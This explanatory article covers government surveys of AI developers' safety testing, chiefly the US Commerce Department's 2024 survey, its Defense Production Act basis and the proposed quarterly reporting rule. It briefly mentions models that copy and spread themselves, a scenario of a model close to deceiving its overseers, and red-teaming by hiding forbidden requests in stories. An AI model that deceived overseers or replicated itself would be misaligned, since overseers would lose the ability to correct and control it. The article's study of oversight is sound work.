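# Government surveys of AI developers' safety testing

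## What governments ask AI developers, and why a developer might answer

In a safety testing survey, a government asks several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) how they test their models and what they found. Governments have sent out these surveys since 2023. Answering is sometimes voluntary and sometimes required by law, as it was when the US Commerce Department sent its questions in January 2024. Governments ask because developers know a great deal about their models that they don't publish.

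Most of these models are large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training turns that skill into an ability to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Developers discover many of a model's abilities, harmful as well as useful, by trying it out after training, because they do not program each ability in. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

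A safety test is any structured check of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. For example, a tester might ask the model two hundred questions about growing a dangerous virus and have biologists grade the replies. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or misbehave, for example by putting a forbidden request inside a story. Many tests produce a percentage, which depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. A tester who switches off the safeguards, gives the model a web browser and allows fifty attempts will get a different figure from one who asks once.

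A developer knows which test it ran, on which version of the model, with what result, and what it changed afterwards. An outsider who has only the result can badly misread it, because a 20% failure rate may describe a draft that the company later retrained or the product that millions of people now use. Developers publish some of this information in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests and their results. Many also publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, safety problems during development and scores on internal tests among the things that developers know and often do not disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently establish that a model used only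 inside a company exists, let alone what it can do.

### Four ways of finding out

The easiest way for a government to get information from a developer is a voluntary request, which the company may refuse without legal penalty. It needs no new law, and the company decides how much to send. Developers' own promises also leave them a lot of discretion over what they share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise that, if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious unmitigated risk, it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". That information "may include" the design and results of its tests. The assessors gave the company 50% for information-sharing, because words like "may" and "aim to" commit it to so little.

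A compulsory survey is a one-off set of questions that a company must answer by law. The answers describe the company's testing on one date, which is a limitation when developers replace their models every few months. A reporting duty is a continuing legal obligation to send or publish specified information, so it can cover new models as developers release them.

Some reporting duties concern accidents rather than tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours such reporting as a way to narrow the gap between what industry and government know. It notes that businesses are usually required to report, while members of the public may do so voluntarily. For anyone interested in testing, the drawback of incident reports is that they arrive after something has gone wrong and don't show the ordinary operations that came before.

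Direct testing means tests that a government or an outside body runs on the model itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a sequence in which companies first hand over the results of their own tests, and over time independent bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, start to run tests too. Those bodies then need access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. With direct testing, the government no longer has to rely on the developer's account of the results, but it still relies on the developer to supply the right version of the model.

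### What a safety report should contain

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the fullest proposal for what such reports should contain. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, and the group takes commercial secrecy seriously. Their scheme matches each kind of information to the people who should receive it.

Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, developers would share information about development and deployment only with government, because a competitor could profit from it. This includes training data, computing power, current and planned training runs, and the uses a company expects for its model. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and harms: the results of safety tests, accidents and near misses, and any evidence that a model can deceive people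 or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also learn what steps a company takes to make its model behave and keep dangerous users away, and when those steps failed. Kolt and colleagues concede that these categories overlap, since a new technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard that rivals would also want.

Their appendix on biology shows how detailed a useful question has to be. A developer would report the size and expertise of its red team, what extra tools the team gave the model, and how much the model added to what a person could already do without AI. President Biden's late 2023 executive order on AI was much less specific. It required developers to report red-team results but, as Kolt and colleagues observe, left the exact content and form of the reports to later rules.

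The government body receiving such reports also needs to keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the authority and staff to act on it, and be independent enough to do so impartially. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and urges governments to build capacity quickly.

Kolt and colleagues propose to encourage companies to take part through reciprocity, with only developers that contribute information receiving any. A company that reports its near misses would then learn about those of other contributors. This is a sensible incentive for a shared scheme, but it gives developers little reason to answer an ordinary government questionnaire whose answers stay within a ministry.

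### Why silence should count against a company

Economists have an argument that a company will answer even when offered nothing in return. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed it for sellers who know more than their customers. Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind.

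Grossman's example is a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples later at no cost. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six. Because the buyer always assumes the worst that fits the seller's words, the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

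Suppose four developers have run the same safety test, and their models fail 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% of it. An official knows the four results but not which company has which, and each company wants the official to think its failure rate is as low as possible. The official begins by assuming that a company that doesn't report its result has the average failure rate, 18%.

| Round | Companies still silent | Rate the official assumes for a silent company | Companies that gain by answering |
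|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 18% | 2% and 10% |
| 2 | 20%, 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | none |

The two best companies answer because the 18% average makes them look worse than they are. The average of the remaining two is then 30%, so the company at 20% has reason to answer too. That leaves one company, and the official knows its result even though it hasn't answered. Economists call this unraveling.

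Grossman proves the result for a single seller, so it doesn't depend on competition between the companies. If the seller would stay silent whether its product was good or bad, the buyer would value a silent seller's product somewhere between the two, and a seller with a good product could do better by disclosing. An official could reason the same way about a single secretive company.

The official has to keep revising the estimate for the silent companies as others answer. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". An official who stayed at 18% after the first two answers would think the other two companies were better than they are. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on disclosure, includes naive readings of silence among the reasons sellers in real markets often withhold information. The official's low opinion must also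 have consequences for the company. A suspicious buyer can pay less, but an official needs some other response, such as a closer inspection or withholding a contract. If a request is voluntary and silence has no such consequence, the company at 40% has little to fear from not answering.

### Where the argument breaks down

The four developers had all run the test, and the official knew it. If the official had not known, a developer with a bad result could have stayed silent and been mistaken for one that had not run the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm their firm's business. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, state the key result: if some sellers do not know their own quality, sellers with poor quality can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

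Suppose there are four more developers that have nothing to disclose because they never ran the test, and that their models would fail 18% of it on average. The companies at 2%, 10% and 20% still answer, but the one at 40% stays silent along with the four that did not test. The average for these five is (4 × 18 + 40) ÷ 5, or 22.4%. The worst company now looks only slightly worse than average, and the official cannot tell it apart from the untested ones. With twelve untested companies instead of four, the company at 20% stays quiet too, because the average for silent companies is 19.7% once the two best have answered.

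A compulsory survey can address this problem directly by asking whether the company ran the test at all. But compulsion can also discourage testing, because a company cannot be made to reveal results it does not have. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them, and Kolt and colleagues raise the same worry about AI safety tests. A law that requires answers may therefore need to require the tests too.

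The argument also fails if nobody can check the answers. The company at 40% could then write "2%", and so could all the others, so the official would learn nothing and be back at 18%. Grossman acknowledges this condition, noting that a diamond's weight is easy to verify but a patient can't test a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Where quality is hard to verify but failure is obvious, he suggests a warranty instead, since a seller of shoddy goods would not want to pay for the breakdowns. A warranty might work for a chatbot that gives customers wrong refunds, but it is much less useful when the failure is help with a biological weapon.

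Milgrom's version makes an even stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify each fact and also the claim "I have reported everything I know". Few officials could verify that claim from a company that runs hundreds of internal tests.

Safety test results are also hard to compare. Unraveling requires a single, well-defined scale of quality, the first assumption on Dranove and Jin's list, and safety tests seldom provide one when each company designs its own. A 2% failure rate on fifty easy questions may be more worrying than a 10% rate after a month of attacks by experts, and a model that is hard to misuse for biology may be easy to misuse for hacking. Companies can also choose which results to show. Milgrom analyses a buyer who has time for only a few of the seller's many pieces of evidence, and finds that the seller presents the most favourable ones. If the buyer knows how many pieces exist,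 they can at least infer that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An official cannot make the same inference without knowing how many tests the company ran.

Kolt and colleagues name four things that make developers hesitate to answer: the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors will not expose themselves in the same way. In the example with four companies, suppose these drawbacks hurt a company as much as adding 12 percentage points to its assumed failure rate. The companies at 2% and 10% still answer. Answering would lower the assumed rate of the company at 20% by only 10 points, from 30%, so it does not answer, and the official cannot tell it from the company at 40%. Kolt and colleagues also discuss confidential handling, protection from lawsuits and penalties for false reports, which would shift this balance.

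A developer that doesn't answer a government survey may be the industry's leader, so its silence is not necessarily a sign of a poor safety record. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research in which restaurants with the very best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to set themselves apart from the bad ones. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, gives a reason why something similar could happen in AI. A company that warns of a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has come, and a rival may respond by making its next investment sooner. In Ding's mathematical model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often for this reason, though a confidential channel can reduce the rival's reaction.

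### Five questions for any survey

How much a government can learn from a given survey depends on a handful of practical details.

A government can only survey companies it knows about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that a regulator may have no right to demand facts about a company's computing power or its models' capabilities until it has shown that a law applies to the company, even though whether the law applies may depend on those facts.

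*Under what power did it ask?* This settles what a company risks by refusing, and whether a false or partial answer carries any penalty.

A request for "safety information" encourages a company to send its best results. The company has less choice about what to report if the question specifies the test, the model version and the conditions. Asking which tests the company did not run addresses the method of concealment that Dye identified.

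Companies are more willing to answer a government's questions if the answers stay secret, but then no one else can judge what they said. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this trade-off for outside assessors who work inside a developer. If the assessors publish nothing, the public cannot judge the scope or quality of their review, and the developer feels no public pressure to fix the problems they found. In one compromise, the developer can correct errors and ask for sensitive passages to be removed, but the assessors keep control of the published text.

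A government laboratory with access to the model could check a company's answers. So could an independent auditor with access to the company's records, or an employee with legal protection for speaking up. Without such a check, an official has only the company's word that a figure is 2% and not 40%.

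## The US Commerce Department's compulsory survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024 the US Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were building, or planning to build, the most powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys defence-related industries, ran it. That same day the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, described the survey at Stanford University. According to the news article *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), she said companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over their safety data "so we can review it". She did not say what the government might do after the review.

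Public documents give the survey's date, its legal basis and the subjects it had to cover. The questions and answers do not appear to be public.

### What the order required

The survey began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Federal Register notice in which BIS later proposed regular reports, quotes the full definition.

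A company could hardly be sure whether its model met that definition before testing it for the dangers in question. The order therefore also set a provisional threshold that needs no safety test: 10^26 computing operations during training, or a thousand times fewer for models that learn from DNA sequences. The larger figure was probably slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. Such a threshold measures danger only roughly. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, pointed out in the same news article that a model below it could still be dangerous.

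BIS lists four kinds of information that the order required from developers:

- their current and planned work on such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, with the measures the company took to improve them and meet its safety objectives;
- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities and risks that concern national security.

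Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they developed models.

On red-teaming, BIS wanted to know whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, find and exploit weaknesses in software, influence real or virtual events, or copy and spread itself. This was fairly specific, but it left out the details that Kolt and colleagues wanted in a biology report. A developer could satisfy the wording of the order with a result and a list of fixes. BIS was free to ask for more in the questionnaire, since the last item on the list was broad enough to allow this.

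### What BIS has disclosed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has disclosed very little about the survey. Its Federal Register notice of September 2024 gives the survey's date and describes the recipients as companies developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The notice also says that BIS collected the information, so at least some companies must have answered. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2024), a BIS press release from the same week, calls the exercise a "pilot survey" and reports no findings. It uses the word "vital" to describe the information that the proposed rule would bring in, not what BIS had learned in January.

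The questionnaire does not seem to be public, nor does a list or count of its recipients or a summary of their answers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, says only that BIS sent surveys to "select companies". BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would cross the thresholds in its proposed rule, but this estimate does not show how many companies it surveyed.

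Even the survey's place in the government's plans was unclear from outside. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun requiring companies to report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (Mayer Brown, 2024) concluded in September that the White House had apparently meant this survey. Raimondo's phrase "every time they train" suggested a continuing duty, but BIS had sent only one set of questions.

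Some of this secrecy is justified. If five companies answer a survey, reporting that two of them found a dangerous capability gives their rivals a strong hint about which two. Still, BIS could have published its blank questionnaire and said how many companies it had asked without revealing anybody's answers. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon announced that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations about obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

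The answers may also have contained fewer test results than Raimondo's description implied. Mayer Brown quotes BIS as writing in September 2024 that the order's computing threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". If BIS applied the same threshold in January, few companies can have had a finished model above it, or red-team results that they were required to send. Most of what they had to report would have been plans and security measures. That information gives the government useful advance notice, but little evidence of how models behave.

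### Where the legal power came from

An executive order can make a company answer questions only if a law passed by Congress allows it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct American industry towards military needs.

Section 705(a) of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks this necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. The section expressly allows him to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS. Section 4.2(a) then required the department to use it on AI developers.

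For most of its history, section 705 had a modest use, which Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024). The government would choose an industry that mattered to defence, survey its companies and write a long report on the industry's condition. BIS assessed artificial intelligence in this way in 1994, three decades before the survey of frontier developers.

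Like those assessments, the 2024 survey was a single set of questions asked once, but its subject was less familiar. BIS explained the connection to defence in its September notice. Makers of military equipment, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and they might soon want to use dual-use foundation models. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS added that hostile states or groups might use the models to develop weapons, so the government had to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare defences.

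The part about reliability resembles an ordinary industry assessment, because an army wants to know whether a component works before depending on it. The part about hostile users is less like one, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not the Pentagon buys it. BIS can better justify that part by the Act's definition of "national defense", which includes homeland security, than by the needs of defence manufacturers.

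Under the BIS survey regulations, Mayer Brown explains, the government can serve a legal demand for the information the survey requests, and a company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment for up to a year. The fine is trivial for businesses that spend billions of dollars on training, but prison for an executive or a public fight with the government over a refusal would be more serious. Section 705 makes failing to respond an offence, so officials do not have to draw conclusions from a company's silence.

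Section 705(d) of the Act also forbids officials to publish information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. BIS promised this protection for all reports under its proposed rule, and the survey relied on the same section. Confidentiality eases companies' fears about trade secrets and reputation, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the answers.

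BIS itself was in a stronger position to check test results, because Section 705(a) would have let it ask for the laboratory records behind a result or question under oath the engineer who ran the test. A government that sends a voluntary request has much weaker powers. BIS has mentioned only the survey, though, and there is no public sign that it inspected anything.

### A power that keeps expiring

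Section 705 lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress missed the deadline in 2025, and most of the government's powers under the Act expired on 30 September, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

Congress revived the Act in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. The updated version, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), lists the few sections that never expire, and section 705 is not one of them. BIS therefore probably could not have used section 705 to send out a new compulsory survey for some weeks in the autumn of 2025.

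The most recent extension, shorter still, came in a stopgap spending law that changed the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). It became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act was therefore in force in early December 2026 but about to expire again.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but section 705 does not depend on that order, so a president could order another survey of AI developers while the Act is in force.

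### Did Biden stretch an emergency law?

Soon after Biden signed the order, critics argued that he had no right to use the Act in this way. Several prominent Republican officials made the argument in the following months, Bullock reports. His fullest example is a comment on the proposed rule sent to BIS by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group. The foundation calls the Act an "emergency" statute and argues that a president should not use it when there is no emergency, for purposes that have no direct connection with producing military goods. This objection reflects a worry about the separation of powers. If a wartime law lets the president question any industry he considers important, he has less need to ask Congress for new laws.

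President George H. W. Bush raised this worry long before the AI survey. In 1992 he signed a bill renewing the Defense Production Act, but objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives" of people who own and work in American businesses. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using the section on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy".

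Bullock thinks the critics have a reasonable complaint about policy but a weak legal case. He points out that nothing in the Act confines section 705 to emergencies, and that Congress has repeatedly broadened the meaning of "national defense", which now covers energy production, space and homeland security. He quotes Baker's own view that "the authority it presents is strong". He also notes that presidents of both parties have used the Act for things other than military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000–2001 and stopping Chinese companies from buying into American semiconductor firms.

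The argument from the Act's wording is the stronger part of this reply. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* confirms that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" over the years, and so expanded the purposes for which a president may use the Act. Limiting the Act to wartime production therefore fits the original 1950 law better than the version in force in 2024.

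The examples show little about how far section 705 reaches, because supplying gas and blocking takeovers are not ways of collecting information. Reviews of foreign takeovers are an especially loose comparison, because the Congressional Research Service treats them as generally separate from the rest of the Act. The examples do show that broad use of the Act was not unusual by 2023.

It is still not unusual for presidents to use the Defense Production Act. In October 2026 Trump used it to raise oil production, after formally declaring that energy shortfalls were a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Some critics object to this. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) agrees with Bullock that both parties have used the Act broadly, but concludes that it has turned into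 "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

The January survey is easier to defend than the rule that followed it. Bullock concedes that BIS's proposal to collect reports indefinitely was new, since earlier assessments had ended with a finished document. BIS had always conducted single surveys under section 705, even if the critics are right that the law was never meant for questions about chatbots and biological weapons.

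No court seems to have settled the matter. Bullock expected that only a developer subject to the requirements could sue, and the leading developers showed no wish to. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, though under section 705 BIS chose the questions.

### A duty to report is not a duty to test

The survey could compel a company to hand over its test results, but not to run tests. Section 4.2(a) of the order required companies to report the results of red-teaming without requiring them to do any, and BIS referred to "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how well the US government could detect an AI emergency, also notes that the order "does not require companies to perform any kind of safety testing".

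Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer uses a powerful model to automate much of its own research. Internal tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, but the company's leaders carry on because they fear their competitors. Wasil and colleagues think that a duty to share red-team results could alert the government to such a danger. It could do so in this scenario because the company has tested for deception. If its leaders had skipped those tests as a waste of time, the company could have answered every question truthfully without revealing the danger.

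The gap also gives companies the reason Matthews and Postlewaite identified for not testing. A developer that spends three months testing whether its model helps with biological weapons must report a worrying result if it finds that the model helps a little, while a developer that doesn't test a similar model has nothing to report.

In January 2024 the problem was probably less severe in practice than in theory. The leading developers had already committed to certain categories of safety tests, as Boak (2024) reports in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. But they did not have to follow a common standard, so officials could not easily have compared their results.

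The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to fix this. The order gave it until 26 July 2024, six months after BIS sent its questions, to write standards for testing. Some people working with the institute said at the time that it had neither the money nor the expertise to do the job properly.

The White House hoped for more from the policy. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Reports of whatever tests a company happened to run could reveal dangers the company had already found, but they could not establish that a model was safe.

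BIS could have narrowed the gap without any new power by asking companies which dangers they had not tested for, and why. The order's broad final category, other information about safety and reliability, would have covered that question. The missing questionnaire would show whether BIS asked it.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers also report what they predict a model will be able to do, particularly where national security is concerned, and how they would shut a model down or delete it in an emergency. A company can make its predictions before it has run any tests, and officials can later compare the predictions with the results.

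A company that answered the survey in early 2024 did not have to tell BIS about a model it first thought of that summer. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews, perhaps every month, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, because these researchers are often the first to notice that a model can do something unexpected. In September 2024, BIS proposed a more formal remedy, which would require developers to report every quarter.

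## The proposed rule for quarterly reports to the Commerce Department

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would turn its one-off survey into a permanent reporting duty. Companies would report every three months on very large training runs and computing clusters, including planned ones. Companies that had answered the January survey in full would report only changes since then.

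BIS never finished the rule, so no company ever filed a report under it. But the draft gives many details that BIS did not disclose about the January survey, such as how it would choose companies and how much work it expected them to do.

### Who would have had to report

Either of two activities would have brought a company under the rule. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a model, as two operations.

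The second was building or otherwise acquiring a large computing cluster. The cluster had to be theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with its machines connected at over 300 gigabits per second. Biden's order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second but counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS dropped that condition, which made it harder to avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings.

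The rule applied to American citizens, residents and organisations, including universities and charities. A foreign company training its model abroad did not have to report, even if millions of Americans used the model. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey.

A company would first email BIS a list of its activities and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions on the four topics in Biden's order: training, model weights, red-team results, and anything else about safety or national security. The draft adds that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Bullock thought this would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible" powers to gather information. The fourth topic was already broad, so the clause mattered mainly by making it harder for companies to argue that a question was outside the rule's scope.

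### One training run under the rule

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a company planned in April to train a model in September using 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The notification due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October, so the company would have had to mention the run. The rule set no deadlines for BIS, so the dates when BIS writes to the company in this timetable are invented.

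| Date | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company notifies BIS of the September run | Fixed quarterly date |
| 25 April | BIS sends its questions | |
| 25 May | The company answers | 30 days |
| 2 June | BIS finds that the company skipped a question | |
| 16 June | The company fills the gap | 14 days |
| 20 June | BIS asks what one of the answers means | |
| 27 June | The company explains | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
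| 15 July | The company notifies BIS again, because the run is still ahead | Fixed quarterly date |
| September | The company trains the model | |
| 15 October | The company reports the finished run | Fixed quarterly date |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The company sends seven quarterly emails affirming that it has no activity to report | Fixed quarterly dates |

After the seventh email, the company could stop writing until it had something new to report. A frontier developer would probably never reach the seventh email, because it would have another large training run under way or in preparation.

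The company's answers in May could describe its plans and security, but they could not include test results for a model that did not exist yet. BIS would have its first regular chance to ask for those results after the October notification, and the company would have 30 days to reply, so it might send them in the second half of November. The rule did not require the company to delay the release until then. If it released the model at the start of November, the public would have been using it for weeks before BIS received the results. BIS would therefore have known for months that a powerful model was coming, but it might not have known what the model could do before its release.

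### Five thousand hours of paperwork

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, they would average about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. That is the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures. If only five reported, they would average 1,000 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, mistakenly described 333 hours as the most BIS expected of any company.

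The Chamber thought the estimate was too low. It said the work would involve the people who run the computing clusters, build the models, do the red-teaming and forecast customers' demand for computing power, as well as the lawyers who support them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote in CCIA (2024) that BIS's figure "vastly underestimates" the work. Neither group gave its own estimate. Even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, each of the 15 companies would need about two full-time employees, which is a small expense for a business that can afford a training run of this size.

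BIS also had to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, which limits the paperwork federal agencies can impose on the public. An agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects information, and it must show a valid control number as proof. Without that number, the government cannot penalise anyone for refusing to answer, even if the survey is compulsory.

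BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under clearance number 0694-0119, which it already had for its surveys of defence-related industries. Those surveys mostly cover topics such as employment, finances, supply chains and production, though some include "a few non-standard questions". BIS said the extra 5,000 hours did not require it to change the estimates behind the clearance.

This was convenient for BIS, but the AI reports did not fit the clearance well. Nearly all of their questions would be non-standard, and BIS would repeat them every quarter with no end date. A new clearance would normally have given the public a chance to comment on the questions themselves. CCIA asked for a similar open consultation on the standard questionnaire.

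### Clues to the January questions

A letter from another trade body, the Software & Information Industry Association, suggests what BIS had asked in January. SIIA (2024) asks BIS to revise several questions in the "initial survey". SIIA wanted BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It also objected that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release, and warned that the benchmarks, or standard tests, that BIS collected to assess general performance would need replacing over time.

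SIIA would have had little reason to raise these points if BIS had not asked about them. The January survey therefore probably requested benchmark scores and asked when a company would pause work on a model and how much say outside evaluators had in the model's release. If so, BIS wanted to know how companies made decisions as well as what their tests had found. The letter does not indicate what the companies answered.

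### What the developers wanted changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both commented on the rule, and neither opposed compulsory reporting in principle, according to Bullock. Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers.

Half-yearly reports would have reduced BIS's advance warning only slightly, because each report looked six months ahead. A company reporting on 15 April would cover its plans until 15 October, when the next report was due. BIS would get no advance notice only of runs that a company both planned and started between reports. Annual reports, which the Chamber proposed, would have reduced the warning much more. Unless BIS also lengthened the planning period, a company with a run scheduled for November would not have to mention it in April, and BIS would first hear of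 it the following year. Both proposals would also have delayed test results, which were already late under the quarterly timetable.

OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Standard questions would also have made the answers easier for BIS to compare. SIIA wanted more open-ended answers to some questions, arguing that safety practices were still changing. BIS could have accommodated both by requiring the same figures from everyone and leaving space for an explanation.

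OpenAI also wanted BIS to use the answers only to make sure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. This limit mattered because BIS also administers export controls. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a briefing by Egan, Simon and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, pointed out that the reports could inform future controls on foreign access to AI models, so a company that truthfully reported a dangerous capability might lose foreign customers. But the legal blog Inside Government Contracts suggested that the government might use the answers to identify models secure enough for defence work, so a company with good results could gain from reporting them.

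The Commerce Department later restricted a developer's models in this way, though without any reports under the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the department sent Anthropic an export-control letter in June 2026. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled the affected models for everyone.

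Nearly everyone who commented worried about leaks. Companies were to notify BIS by email, and reports on how each frontier developer protects its weights would be valuable to a foreign spy. SIIA warned against emailing an encrypted file and then emailing its password separately, because anyone who broke into the recipient's inbox would get both. The trade groups also asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests.

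### What the safety groups wanted added

The model-testing organisation METR noted that BIS's explanation of the rule lists the dangers BIS wanted to hear about, such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but the binding text mentions only "relevant AI red-team testing". METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) proposed moving the list into the rule, so that a company could not decide for itself that its biology results were irrelevant.

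METR also found a problem with the draft's wording. The draft asks what a company has done "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but if a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means the model is more dangerous.

METR suggested specific tests for the questionnaire. On hacking, for instance, BIS could ask how many of the 40 professional-level challenges in the Cybench benchmark a model solved. It could also request studies comparing people working with and without the model, and ask how experienced the participants were, how long they had, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. An official could use those details to judge whether a reassuring result came from a weak test. METR expected newer tests to replace the ones it named, which is a good reason to list them in a questionnaire that BIS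 can revise rather than in the regulation.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked for much more in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. This would have fixed the worst fault in the timetable. In the example above, a company that found in early October that its new model was unexpectedly good at hacking would have told BIS that month instead of waiting for the questionnaire.

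The institute also wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-teaming, because an average can hide the results that matter most. In its example, 100 biologists test a model and find that on average it gives them 10% more help towards a biological weapon than other methods. Ten of them get 20% more help, and another ten get no extra help. A company could truthfully report the average, but the government would want to know what the most successful ten had done. The institute also suggested including anonymous profiles of the testers, showing their expertise and any financial ties to the company.

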